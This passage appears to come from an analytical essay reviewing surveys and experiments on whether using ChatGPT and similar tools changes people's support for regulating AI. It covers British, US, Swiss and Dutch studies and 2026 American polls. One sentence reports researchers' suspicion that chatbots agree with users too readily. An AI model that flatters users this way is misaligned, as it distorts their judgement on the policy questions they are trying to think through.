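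The January 2025 preprint of *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that the share of officials who agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support grew from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, though the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. A change in the party mix cannot explain the overall rise, because the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans, who are less favourable to regulation.

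Officials' views on particular policies did not change significantly. Across the two years combined, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation, and 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. A majority opposed a universal basic income. None of the fifteen policies specifically called for safety testing before release, so the study can't show whether support for pre-deployment measures rose or fell.

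The lack of change on these policies is less certain than the rise in general support. Every official answered the general question, but each saw only five of the fifteen policies, so each policy received about 170 answers a year. With groups that small, a difference of up to about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. A rise as large as the 18 points on the general question would probably have been noticeable, but a smaller one could have been missed.

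Officials' expectations of what AI would do between 2025 and 2050 did not change significantly either. Large majorities already expected more surveillance and misinformation. So officials became more willing to regulate AI without expecting noticeably more harm from it. ChatGPT may have made the effects they already expected seem nearer. Or AI laws may have become a normal subject of political discussion by 2023, so that agreeing with a general statement about regulation took less thought. Hatz and colleagues did not test either explanation.

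Across both years, 54% of officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years. OpenAI's argument for early release depends on policymakers learning from experience. Officials supported regulation more strongly after ChatGPT came out, but because these percentages combine both years, they do not show whether officials also felt better informed.

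### Use, news coverage and other events

Comparing opinion at two dates tells us little about the separate effects of use, news coverage and other events, as the Swiss figures show. By the second wave, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, including 15% who used it regularly. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers had risen by about 6 percentage points. If news and other events affected users and non-users equally, each row below would produce that rise.

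| Effect of use on those who tried ChatGPT | Effect of news and other events on everyone |
|---|---|
| Opposition rises by 14 points | None |
| None | Opposition rises by 6 points |
| Opposition falls by 5 points | Opposition rises by 8.5 points |

In the last row, using ChatGPT makes people more relaxed about AI, as those who predict complacency would expect, but opposition still rises because of other things people see and hear. A two-wave survey would produce the same results in all three cases.

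News coverage leads people to try chatbots, and widespread use leads to more coverage. Coverage that would not have appeared without the release is part of the effect of public access, but OpenAI's claim that people learn from experience depends on the effect of personal use. If ChatGPT changed opinion mainly through news coverage, a striking demonstration of a system that few people could use might have had the same effect.

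Other events between the two American waves are harder to attribute to ChatGPT's release. Companies released GPT-4, rival chatbots and several image generators. ChatGPT's success hastened some of these releases, but others would have happened anyway. People's trust in banks, hospitals or governments may also have changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

More frequent surveys would help date changes in opinion. If opposition had jumped in the week of a Senate hearing, for instance, use of AI tools would be an unlikely cause. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024) describes a survey that has questioned eleven Americans a day since April 2024. Jones had run a weekly survey from 2020 but last updated it in April 2022, so neither series covers the release of ChatGPT.

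In Jones's surveys, average support for AI development was about half a point above neutral on a seven-point scale in April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and about one point above in spring 2024. This apparent doubling, the opposite of what the Swiss study might lead one to expect, may be due to a change in the question. Jones first asked whether people opposed or supported AI development, and later whether they agreed with a statement supporting it. People tend to agree with statements put to them, so the new wording alone could have raised the average.

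The daily series covers the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Jones estimates that support for AI development peaked around April 2025 and then fell by about one point a year until May 2026, when his analysis ends. Support might have recovered if the launch had reassured the public, but the trend shows no recovery. However, a straight line fitted to noisy daily figures could miss a brief recovery, and people can find AI less frightening without wanting more of it.

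None of the three before-and-after studies compares the opinions of users and non-users, as US polls from 2026 do.

| Study | Interviewed the same people again? | Asked about use of ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland | Apparently not | Only in 2023 |
| Dubèl and colleagues, Netherlands | Yes | Yes, in 2023 |
| Hatz and colleagues, United States | No, separate samples | No |

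The Swiss researchers could compare the two groups in 2023, but they would not know how the users had felt about AI before trying ChatGPT. The Dutch team could make a better comparison. It asked people whether they had only heard of ChatGPT, had tried it once or a few times, or used it regularly, but then counted all of them as "aware". The same data could show whether people who first tried ChatGPT during 2023 changed their views more than those who only heard about it. Selection effects could still distort that result, but experiments, including a British one, can avoid them.

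## Two experiments on personal experience with AI

In 2023, two research teams used random assignment to test whether personal experience with AI changes people's political views. In Britain, one team had people do office work with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it were less worried about AI and less supportive of government limits than those who did not, but more supportive of state-provided training. In the United States, the other team told workers that either an algorithm or a human manager had chosen their task. The workers disliked being managed by an algorithm, but this did not change their views on whether governments should use one.

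### Office work with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK from 19 to 28 July 2023, reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. A companion paper, *No Great Equalizer* (2023), covers how well participants did the tasks.

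The researchers could not build ChatGPT into the survey, so they needed people who already had an account. To find them, the polling company YouGov asked 34,211 people that spring whether they had used ChatGPT. About 82% never had, and 16% had their own account. Most participants were still beginners. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it despite having an account. About two-thirds were men and nearly four-fifths had a degree, so the group was more male and better educated than the working-age population.

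The tasks became harder as the survey went on:

- Email. Participants improved a rude and badly spelled message about a dispute at work.
- Assessment. They read two texts of about 500 words, one for and one against a universal basic income, and judged how persuasive each was.
- Comprehension. They answered three questions about a difficult passage from a practice test for American law schools.

YouGov paid participants twice its normal rate, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus, which gave people a reason to take the tasks seriously. The typical participant spent 28 minutes on the whole survey, including the questions after the tasks.

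Participants first said how likely they were to lose their job within five years to a machine or to someone with better technological skills. They then agreed or disagreed with four general statements about AI, and said whether the government should be responsible for providing jobs, training and a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed. Finally, they placed themselves on a left-right scale and wrote a short answer about what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work.

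### Less worry and less support for limits

The table shows the share of each group that agreed with a statement or thought an event was likely. Most of the differences were too large to be plausibly due to chance.

| Statement or event | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use it | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (−16.3 to −4.1) |
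| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (−14.2 to −2.4) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (+3.1 to +14.5) |
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (+1.4 to +13.6) |
| A machine or software will replace me at work | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (−7.4 to +2.0) |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (−3.3 to +3.7) |

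These figures come from the appendix of the 2024 draft, and the intervals follow from its standard errors. The draft's main text gives slightly different ranges of 7 to 10 points for the threat and the limits, and 5 to 8 points for the benefits.

This is fairly good evidence for the forecast that using AI makes people more relaxed about it. Haslberger and colleagues assigned ChatGPT at random, so a selection effect can't easily explain the result, and they had predicted the opposite. But the change was modest. A clear majority of the people encouraged to use ChatGPT still wanted the government to limit some forms of AI, and the true effect could be as small as 2 points or as large as 14.

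The answers about a threat to humanity are harder to justify as learning. Someone who improves an email with ChatGPT learns something about whether AI is useful at work, but very little about what a much more capable system might do in ten years. The result therefore supports the view that people judge AI by the product they can use. The written answers also support this view. The people encouraged to use ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the limitations of current AI, and one theme in such answers was that it was a useful tool but could not replace people. That impression might be a sensible reason to worry less about ChatGPT, but it is a poor reason to worry less about its successors.

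The statement about government limits is also vague. One participant may have thought of facial recognition in the street, another of students cheating, and a third of safety tests for new models. Nobody was asked specifically about pre-deployment measures, so it is unclear whether the 8-point fall applies to them.

Two features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers told the comparison group to avoid ChatGPT, which might have led some people to think about restricting AI. In a pre-test, they tried a group that heard nothing about AI, but its answers were worse and many of its members used ChatGPT anyway. Participants also answered the questions straight after the tasks and could easily guess what the study was about. Some may have been more favorable to AI because they thought the researchers expected it, or because they had just enjoyed an easier half hour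 than usual.

Haslberger and colleagues think their estimates are conservative, because even the comparison group already knew something about ChatGPT and complete beginners might have been more impressed. That is plausible for people who hadn't got round to trying it, but less so for people who avoided it because they distrusted it, since they might have taken every mistake as confirmation.

### More support for training

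Participants who wanted fewer limits on AI also wanted the state to do more for workers. On a five-point scale, encouragement to use ChatGPT raised support for government training by 0.21 points (95% interval 0.09 to 0.33). Support for guaranteed jobs rose by 0.14 points and support for the unemployed by 0.13, but both intervals just include zero. Encouraged participants also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on a scale from 0 to 10 (0.06 to 0.59).

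The 2024 draft's abstract and table of results both attribute the greater support for jobs and benefits to the group encouraged to use ChatGPT. One sentence in the draft attributes it instead to the control group, who were told not to use ChatGPT, but this must be a slip. The published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), agrees with the draft's abstract and table. It concludes in its abstract that exposure to generative AI strengthens support for "activating" social policy, meaning policies such as training that help people find or keep work. University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) also attributes the effect to the participants who had ChatGPT. The published abstract no longer mentions the move to the left, and its narrower claim fits the table better, because training is the only one of the three policies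 with a clear effect.

Political economists usually explain such attitudes by personal risk. A worker who sees a machine do part of her job begins to fear losing that job, so she wants the state to provide benefits or training as a form of insurance. Haslberger and colleagues preregistered three predictions based on this model: using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs, worsen their opinion of AI and increase their support for social policy. Only the third came true. Because using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs, personal risk can't explain why their support for training rose.

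They therefore prefer a model based on concern for others, which they call "sociotropic". In this model, a worker finds ChatGPT useful and expects to benefit from it. But she realises that it could replace people who are less able to adapt, and she wants the government to help them. She might also think that AI will make the country rich enough to afford that help. The model predicts no increase in fear for one's own job, a better opinion of AI and more support for social policy, which is what the experiment found.

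The evidence against the personal-risk model is stronger than the evidence for the second model, concern about others. Haslberger and colleagues had not registered the second model's predictions in advance, and they never asked participants directly whether they feared for other people's jobs. The written answers don't give it much support either. If using ChatGPT had made people think more about workers who might lose their jobs, they should have written more about retraining and income support, but they wrote slightly less. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these participants may have thought such help would not be needed on a large scale, but then it is odd that they supported it more.

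Men and women also reacted differently. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for government training by about 0.28 points and left women's unchanged. It raised men's support for the unemployed by about the same amount but lowered women's. Men made up two-thirds of the sample, so the average hides this split. A general concern for others should not have affected only men, although the groups are small enough that chance could have exaggerated the difference. Support for limits on AI fell in both groups, by about 8 points among men and 11 among women.

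Another possible explanation is the topic of the assessment task. One group used ChatGPT to help weigh arguments for and against a universal basic income, minutes before answering questions about what the state owes the unemployed. The other group read the same two texts without ChatGPT. If ChatGPT made the case for government help more persuasive, the participants who used it could have become more supportive without thinking about AI's effect on jobs. Repeating the experiment with a task about gardening or travel would test this.

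The move to the left may have resulted from the order of the questions. People placed themselves on the left–right scale after answering questions about social policy, and Haslberger and colleagues think that some called themselves more left-wing to be consistent with those answers. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers Western Europe, found by contrast that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and of the left. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because that paper measures exposure by occupation rather than by whether someone has used a chatbot. But the leftward move in the British experiment is not a safe guide to how AI users will vote.

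### An algorithm as manager

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv were interested in a different kind of experience, in which AI makes a decision about someone. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), they tracked the attitudes of more than 1,500 workers, and the results appeared in the *British Journal of Political Science*. The workers were Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. The experiment began in February 2023, when only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, and had several steps:

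1. Workers completed a survey for $0.80. Among questions on other subjects, they said whether they would support using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for various public decisions, such as who should get parole or food stamps and where the police should patrol.
2. Margalit and Raviv then offered them another job of about eight minutes. They could sort short texts for $1 or rate comments for $3. The advertisement described the better-paid job as suitable for people who were good at seeing the bigger picture, so that workers would want it for more than the money.
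3. Three days later, each worker learned which job he or she had been given. The message named either an algorithm or a member of staff as the one who had judged the worker's suitability. In reality, Margalit and Raviv had assigned the jobs at random, and the work was the same whatever its title.
4. Workers read eight expert comments and rated how positive or negative they were. For some workers, seven of the eight described benefits of AI; for others, seven described its risks. The rest read about fashion.
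5. Between four and seven days after the task, a seemingly unconnected employer asked the workers about algorithms in public policy again. (King's College London's summary puts this survey weeks later.)

The disguise in the last step matters because people who recognise a study may try to give the answers they think the researchers want. The British experiment had no such disguise.

Workers who believed an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied with the assignment than those who believed a person had. They also put less effort into the work and were probably less accurate. More than a third of all workers commented on the decision when given the chance, and most of these had been refused the better job. Some complained that an algorithm could not know them or might have a bug, and others made much the same complaint about the human manager.

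But working for the algorithm did not change what people thought about AI in government, even when it had refused them the job they wanted. Margalit and Raviv combined the policy questions into a single index. Their largest estimate of the algorithm's effect on this index was 0.010, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.025. Reading about the benefits of AI moved people 0.043 to 0.045 towards supporting its use. The algorithm may therefore have had a small effect, but one as large as the effect of the reading is unlikely.

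A short delay doesn't explain the difference, because Margalit and Raviv also asked about policy immediately after the task, and the algorithm had no effect then either. Inattention doesn't seem to be the reason either, since 73% of the workers assigned by the algorithm later remembered that it was an algorithm.

### Why the reading had more effect

The reading changed people's views even when it contradicted them. Workers sceptical about algorithms became more favourable after reading about the benefits, and favourable workers became less so after reading about the risks. Reading about risks had little effect on people who were already sceptical. Reading cheerful comments about fashion did not make views of AI more favourable, so the effect did not come from good mood alone.

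But the effect depended a lot on the decision. Reading about benefits made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to look for illegal construction, and reading about risks made them 8 points less likely. The effect on parole was small. People were most opposed to algorithms in decisions that punish individuals, and reading eight short comments did not change that.

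The results agree with the political scientist Diana Mutz's 1994 argument that personal experience often stays unconnected to politics unless the media or political leaders make the connection. Someone who loses a job may blame a bad manager or bad luck. But if the news reports thousands of similar losses and an argument about whose policies caused them, the same person may start to see the loss as a reason to vote differently. Similarly, a worker refused a job by an algorithm may conclude only that this employer has a bad algorithm. The worker learns nothing from the refusal about whether algorithms should make other decisions, such as who gets parole.

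Margalit and Raviv offer two other explanations. People may make the connection but think that public decisions should depend on what is good for society, whatever happened to them personally. Or they may connect their experience only with similar uses of AI, while the survey questions were broader. A worker turned down by an algorithm might oppose the government using one to hire staff, but not mind it using one to decide where to put street lights. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. Education and news coverage could help if people fail to connect experience with policy, but there may be nothing to correct if they deliberately put their own experience aside.

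Either way, the result is a problem for OpenAI's argument that experience of AI leads to regulation. In this experiment, experience led to complaints to an employer, which resemble the product feedback that ChatGPT's users send to OpenAI. Only information about AI's wider effects changed opinions about policy. Giving people eight comments to read would have been a better way to involve them in decisions about how governments use AI than having an algorithm manage their work.

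### How the two experiments fit together

The British and American experiments differed in almost every way that could affect their results, so the findings may not be contradictory, even though using ChatGPT changed opinions about AI and working for an algorithm did not.

| | Britain: Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia | United States: Margalit and Raviv |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with AI | Using ChatGPT as a tool | Receiving a task from a supposed algorithm |
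| What people could learn | How useful ChatGPT was for three tasks | That an algorithm had accepted or refused them |
| Main political questions | Should the government limit AI? What does it owe workers? | Should governments let algorithms make public decisions? |
| Time of the questions | Straight after the tasks | After the task and again four to seven days later |
| Effect of the experience | Less support for limits, more for training | No measurable change |

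Using a helpful tool is a more pleasant introduction to AI than working under an algorithm that may refuse a raise, and it is also more informative. After three tasks, the British participants had some idea what ChatGPT could do, but the American workers never saw how their algorithm worked or whether its judgments were good. Because using ChatGPT gave participants information about AI, the British result may be closer to the American result about reading than to the one about the algorithmic manager.

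Participants were also asked different questions: whether the government should limit AI in one experiment, and whether it should use AI in the other. A person can want strict rules for companies and efficient algorithms for street lighting, or want a human to decide every parole case and see no need to restrict chatbots. The two experiments would therefore not contradict each other even if the same people had taken part in both.

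The American questions were much closer to those in the Swiss surveys by Baumann and colleagues, which also asked whether AI should decide matters such as parole. Opposition in Switzerland rose between 2022 and 2023. If experience with AI rarely changes such opinions and information sometimes does, news about AI explains the rise better than people's own use of ChatGPT. This is tentative, because being managed by an algorithm differs from using a chatbot, and the reading had little effect on opinions about parole.

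Margalit and Raviv's result is also hard to reconcile with the Dutch study, in which exposure to more negative newspaper coverage did not predict people's opinion of ChatGPT. The difference may be that Margalit and Raviv's workers had to read every comment and judge its tone, and seven of the eight comments took the same side. Newspaper readers can skip articles about AI, and the selection they see is usually more balanced. The experiment measures the effect of information on people who pay attention to it, which may be larger than its usual effect.

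### Experiments with newer systems

Both experiments took place when many people knew little about chatbots, and the systems have improved a great deal since. A more recent experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), tested whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views about how chatbots should behave. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel.

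Six of the twelve policy topics concerned chatbots. Participants rated, for example, how far they agreed that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default, or that a chatbot should use a person's past conversations without telling that person. They answered before and after a conversation that lasted about ten minutes on average. Of those who discussed a chatbot topic, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved up or down by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of this is probably because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

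To judge whether the changes were reasonable, Hewitt and colleagues compared them with the results of earlier deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, and organisers measure opinion before and afterwards. On the questions about chatbots, people who discussed the topic with an AI tended to move in the same direction as poll participants had. The researchers found no evidence of this pattern among people who talked about travel. They concluded that the topic of conversation had changed people's views, rather than the experience of chatting with an AI.

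This result agrees with Margalit and Raviv, and it is more relevant to ordinary users because the participants used a chatbot themselves. It isn't conclusive, though. The travel group was much smaller, so a weak effect would have been harder to detect, and there was no comparison group without AI. Someone who already uses ChatGPT every day may also have little to learn from a ten-minute chat about travel.

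The result also makes the alternative explanation of the British findings more plausible. If discussing a policy with a chatbot can change people's opinion of it, asking ChatGPT about a universal basic income might well have affected what people thought the government should do for the unemployed.

A user who wants to know whether chatbots need stricter rules may ask a chatbot, which is made by a company that would have to follow those rules. Hewitt and colleagues found little difference between the six models' effects on opinion, which is some evidence that no single company was pushing its own line. But the comparison could not detect a bias that all six companies shared. Unlike deliberative polls, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. Opinions became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect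 that chatbots may agree with users too readily, whereas another citizen would have argued back.

*How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a larger experiment that Haslberger and Gingrich have planned with Patrick Emmenegger, with 3,000 participants in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants watch one video of expert predictions about AI and the economy, and another that simulates working with an AI or competing against one. Each video has a positive and a negative version. Margalit and Raviv had already compared information with experience, but they studied the experience of being managed by an algorithm and people's views on algorithms in government. The new experiment covers AI as a colleague or rival and views on social policy. The researchers expect experience to matter more for concrete policies such as compensation, and expert predictions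 to matter more for abstract goals about the direction of technology. Their conference abstract gives no results. Watching a simulated colleague is also a weaker experience than using ChatGPT, so a small effect would be hard to interpret.

Information does not always change policy views either. Weisstanner and van Kersbergen (2025), in *Managing the Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, gave decision-makers in firms information about AI. It made them somewhat more likely to express concern, but did not significantly change the policies they preferred. Firms with a lot of AI experience were more concerned about AI than others and also more opposed to regulating it. That comparison is not experimental, and a firm that has invested heavily in AI has a reason to oppose rules that would cost it money. But it does show that greater concern can accompany lower support for regulation, whereas in the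 British experiment both fell.

### From opinions to action

None of these experiments followed people for longer than a few days or recorded whether they did anything about AI policy. Someone who is enthusiastic about ChatGPT after half an hour may be less so after a year, if it has misled them in that time. The 8-point fall in support for limits could grow, fade or reverse with longer use.

People who become less worried will not necessarily become less active. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research from Vienna and Munich in which a stronger belief that AI destroys jobs made people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to take part in political debates about future technology. Fear may make people feel that they have no say in decisions about AI. If using ChatGPT weakens the belief that AI destroys jobs,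 it could lower support for regulation and still increase participation. The British experiment can't test this, because its questions were about people's own jobs, not jobs in general, and it did not measure participation.

AI tools may also make it easier to take part in a debate without making the debate better. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into small online groups, some with AI writing tools and some without, to discuss topics that included universal basic income. People with access to a chat assistant wrote comments averaging about 29 words, compared with 19 in the groups without AI, and said that AI would make them more willing to join online discussions. But they found one another's comments less informative. These conversations took place on a platform built for research, but AI could affect submissions to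 governments in the same way, with more people writing to officials and officials learning less from each letter.

Measuring real participation would take a much larger experiment, because few people ever write to a regulator. Suppose that 2% of people without a chatbot would write to one in a year, and that using a chatbot raised this to 3%, an increase of half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group and would have to follow them all for a year. Each group would be more than seven times the size of either group in the British experiment.

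## What American users and non-users want from government

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more. Frequent users differed from other people far more in their feelings about AI than in their views on regulation. Among frequent users, 40% were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious. Among people who had never or rarely used AI, 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious.

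Navigator has a stake in the subject. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), its poll from the previous December, describes it as a project led by the polling firms Global Strategy Group and GBAO, with advisers from progressive organisations and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions. Navigator Research's *Our Mission* says it writes guides for turning poll results into "winning policy arguments". Navigator interviewed 1,000 registered voters for the December poll, plus extra members of some groups, from an online panel that people choose to join. People who sign up for online surveys may well use AI more than others do.

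A survey without these drawbacks had similar results. For the summer edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 US adults in June and July. They came from a probability-based panel, whose members are chosen at random instead of volunteering. The center counted people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they had used it less often.

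| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 21% | 45% | 34% |
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 53% | 76% | 91% |
| Expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over ten years | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expected a negative effect | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Said the government had done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Said it had done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
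| Said it had done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Non-users were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect a negative effect, but only 8 points more likely to say the government had done too little. Chance could produce a difference of about 9 points between groups of this size, so the 8-point gap may not be real. Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points on that question.

Heavy users were also the least likely to say the government had done too much. Subtracting the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little" gives 58 points for non-users, 62 for light users and 57 for heavy users. Heavy users were more often satisfied with the existing rules, but they did not want fewer rules.

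### Why feelings differ more than policy views

People who are enthusiastic about AI often still want it regulated. In October, Navigator Research found that 57% of people who said they loved the technology wanted more regulation. The spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from February and March, grouped people by the effect they expected AI to have on the country. Of those who expected a very positive effect, 43% said the government had done too little, though this group had only 84 people. The share was 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 83% among those who expected a very negative effect.

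These figures help explain why use is so weakly related to support for rules. If heavy users and non-users with the same expectations had given the same answers about regulation, then given each group's mix of expectations that spring, about 63% of heavy users and 70% of non-users would have said the government had done too little. The actual figures were 60% and 67%, which is the same gap of 7 points. The calculation leaves out people who were unsure what AI would do, including 23% of non-users, but it suggests that different expectations are enough to explain the gap.

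The gap is small because the groups' expectations overlap. In the spring, 38% of heavy users expected AI to do equal amounts of good and harm, and another 34% expected more harm than good. Someone can use a chatbot every day for work and still expect it to harm schools or privacy.

On some issues, users are about as worried as non-users. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a summary of a Rutgers survey from summer 2026, reports that people who use AI also worry about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring interviews, about 42% of working heavy users feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with about 46% of working non-users. Similarly, in the British experiment, using ChatGPT improved people's opinion of AI but had no clear effect on fear for their own jobs.

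Heavy users did have clearer views about who should regulate AI. When the center asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 42% of non-users were unsure, compared with 28% of heavy users. Heavy users preferred the federal government by 57% to 15%, and non-users by 38% to 20%. If OpenAI's argument for early release is right, users should develop such preferences. But heavy users had also heard much more about AI, so they could have formed their views by following the news. An interest in AI could explain both their heavy use and their attention to the news.

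### Selection effects in both directions

The 8-point gap between American non-users and heavy users is close to the 8-point fall in support for limits that Haslberger and colleagues found when they assigned people to use ChatGPT. However, people who already like AI are more likely to use it, and this selection would make the American gap larger than the effect of use.

Other selection effects may make the 8-point gap smaller. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was higher among people with more education, higher incomes and more knowledge of AI. If American heavy users are also better educated and know more about AI, they would have supported regulation more before they began using it, and use could have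 lowered their support by more than 8 points.

Age is a poor substitute for a question about AI use, because polls differ on which age groups want more from government. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May and found that 69% of those under 30 thought it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 84% of those aged 65 or over. Older people use AI less, so this result alone could suggest that use makes people complacent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, however, adults under 30 were the most likely of any age group to say the government had done too little (74%). Those aged 30 to 49, who used AI the most, were the least likely to say so (64%).

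Users and non-users may also have become more alike since 2023. In May of that year, YouGov (2023) found that a quarter of American adults used AI tools at least somewhat often, and 52% of this group thought tools that generate text would be good for society. Only 19% of all adults agreed, which implies about 8% of those who used AI less often or not at all, 44 points below the more frequent users. In summer 2026, heavy users were only about 17 points more likely than everyone else to expect a positive effect from AI. The questions differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap would be expected to narrow if enthusiasts tried AI first and less enthusiastic people followed. Long experience may also have disappointed some of the enthusiasts.

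Most Americans wanted AI regulated before they used it regularly. In the same 2023 poll, nearly three-quarters wanted the government to regulate it somewhat or heavily. Public support for regulation therefore didn't require regular use, although hearing about ChatGPT may have contributed.

### Knowledge and perceived risk in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also provides a check on the American results. People in all seven countries supported regulation, most strongly in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg did not compare support among users and non-users, but they found that support was higher among people who thought AI risky and among those who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, including one about deepfakes.

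Using AI could therefore affect support for regulation in two opposite ways. It could teach people more about the technology, and people who know more are more likely to support regulation. It could also make AI seem less risky, which is associated with opposing regulation. If both happen, the effects may partly cancel out. But the survey found only correlations, so it doesn't show that teaching people about deepfakes would make them want rules. Using a chatbot also may not teach the sort of facts the survey asked about.

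Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment on the kind of regulation people wanted. Each respondent saw pairs of invented proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals differed at random in three ways:

- whether the aim was to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international.

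Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. People preferred safety in every country, though in China the difference could have been due to chance. The preference was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, hard to predict or likely to affect them personally.

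This is a better test of what people want than a question about "more regulation", because respondents had to choose between aims. In the Fox News poll, which offered a similar choice, 80% of voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Neither result shows whether respondents want protection before or after release.

Other general questions about regulation in American surveys also don't specify whether it should apply before or after deployment. In the Rutgers survey, about three-quarters of Americans supported more specific post-deployment rules that would require employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about customers. Navigator Research came closer to asking about pre-deployment rules when it had people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Nearly half chose independent experts outside government and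 the industry, and a third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new drugs before companies can sell them. But a person can trust such an agency without wanting it to approve each new model, and Navigator did not report these answers separately for AI users.

### How much wider use could change national opinion

Navigator Research's national figure of 66% includes frequent users, so comparing their 62% support with it understates how far they differ from everyone else. If frequent users were 40% of the sample, support among the others must have been about 69% (40% of 62 plus 60% of 68.7 is 66). The real share was probably nearer half. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that about half of their respondents used AI daily or weekly, which they counted as frequent use. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job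 Protection*, similarly found that 53% of voters used an AI tool at least once a week. If half of Navigator's sample were frequent users, support among the others would be 70%, and the gap would be 8 points, about the same as in the Annenberg survey.

If using AI lowered support for regulation by 7 to 10 points, roughly the range Haslberger and colleagues gave for their British participants, then going from no users to half the population would lower national support by 3.5 to 5 points. But support for more regulation in Navigator's polling rose from 60% to 66% between December 2025 and October 2026.

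Use can't have spread that far in those ten months, because half the population was already using AI weekly at the start. If the share of frequent users grew from 50% to 60%, the same effect would lower national support by only 0.7 to 1 point. Other influences would have had to raise support by about 7 points to produce the 6-point rise. If the other half of the population also became frequent users, support would fall by 3.5 to 5 points, and a majority would still want more regulation.

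This comparison is only illustrative. The British result comes from a single short session in 2023 and may not apply to Americans who start using AI now or have used it for years. The British question was about limiting some forms of AI, while answers to a question about more regulation depend partly on how much regulation people think already exists. Wider use of AI may also change the views of people who don't use it.

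The 6-point rise is uncertain too. If the October sample was as large as December's, chance could account for a change of about 4 points. Russell and colleagues described the December option as more regulation to limit AI's "potential negative impact on society", so a difference in wording could also have affected the comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found no statistically significant change between spring and summer, when the share saying the government had done too little went from 65% to 68%.

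Most of Navigator's rise was among Democrats, whose support grew from 63% to 74%, while Republicans' support grew only from 59% to 61%. If AI use had caused the rise, support would probably not have grown so unevenly, since heavy use was about equally common among Democrats and Republicans in the Annenberg survey. Democrats may instead have become more critical of how a Republican administration was handling AI. In the Annenberg survey, however, Republicans' support rose slightly more than Democrats'.

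The center interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer and asked each time how often they used AI, so it could have tested the effect of use better than any of these comparisons. But its report gives only the average change for everyone. Comparing heavy users in the two waves doesn't isolate that effect, because some people moved from one group to another between interviews.

### AI is a growing but secondary priority

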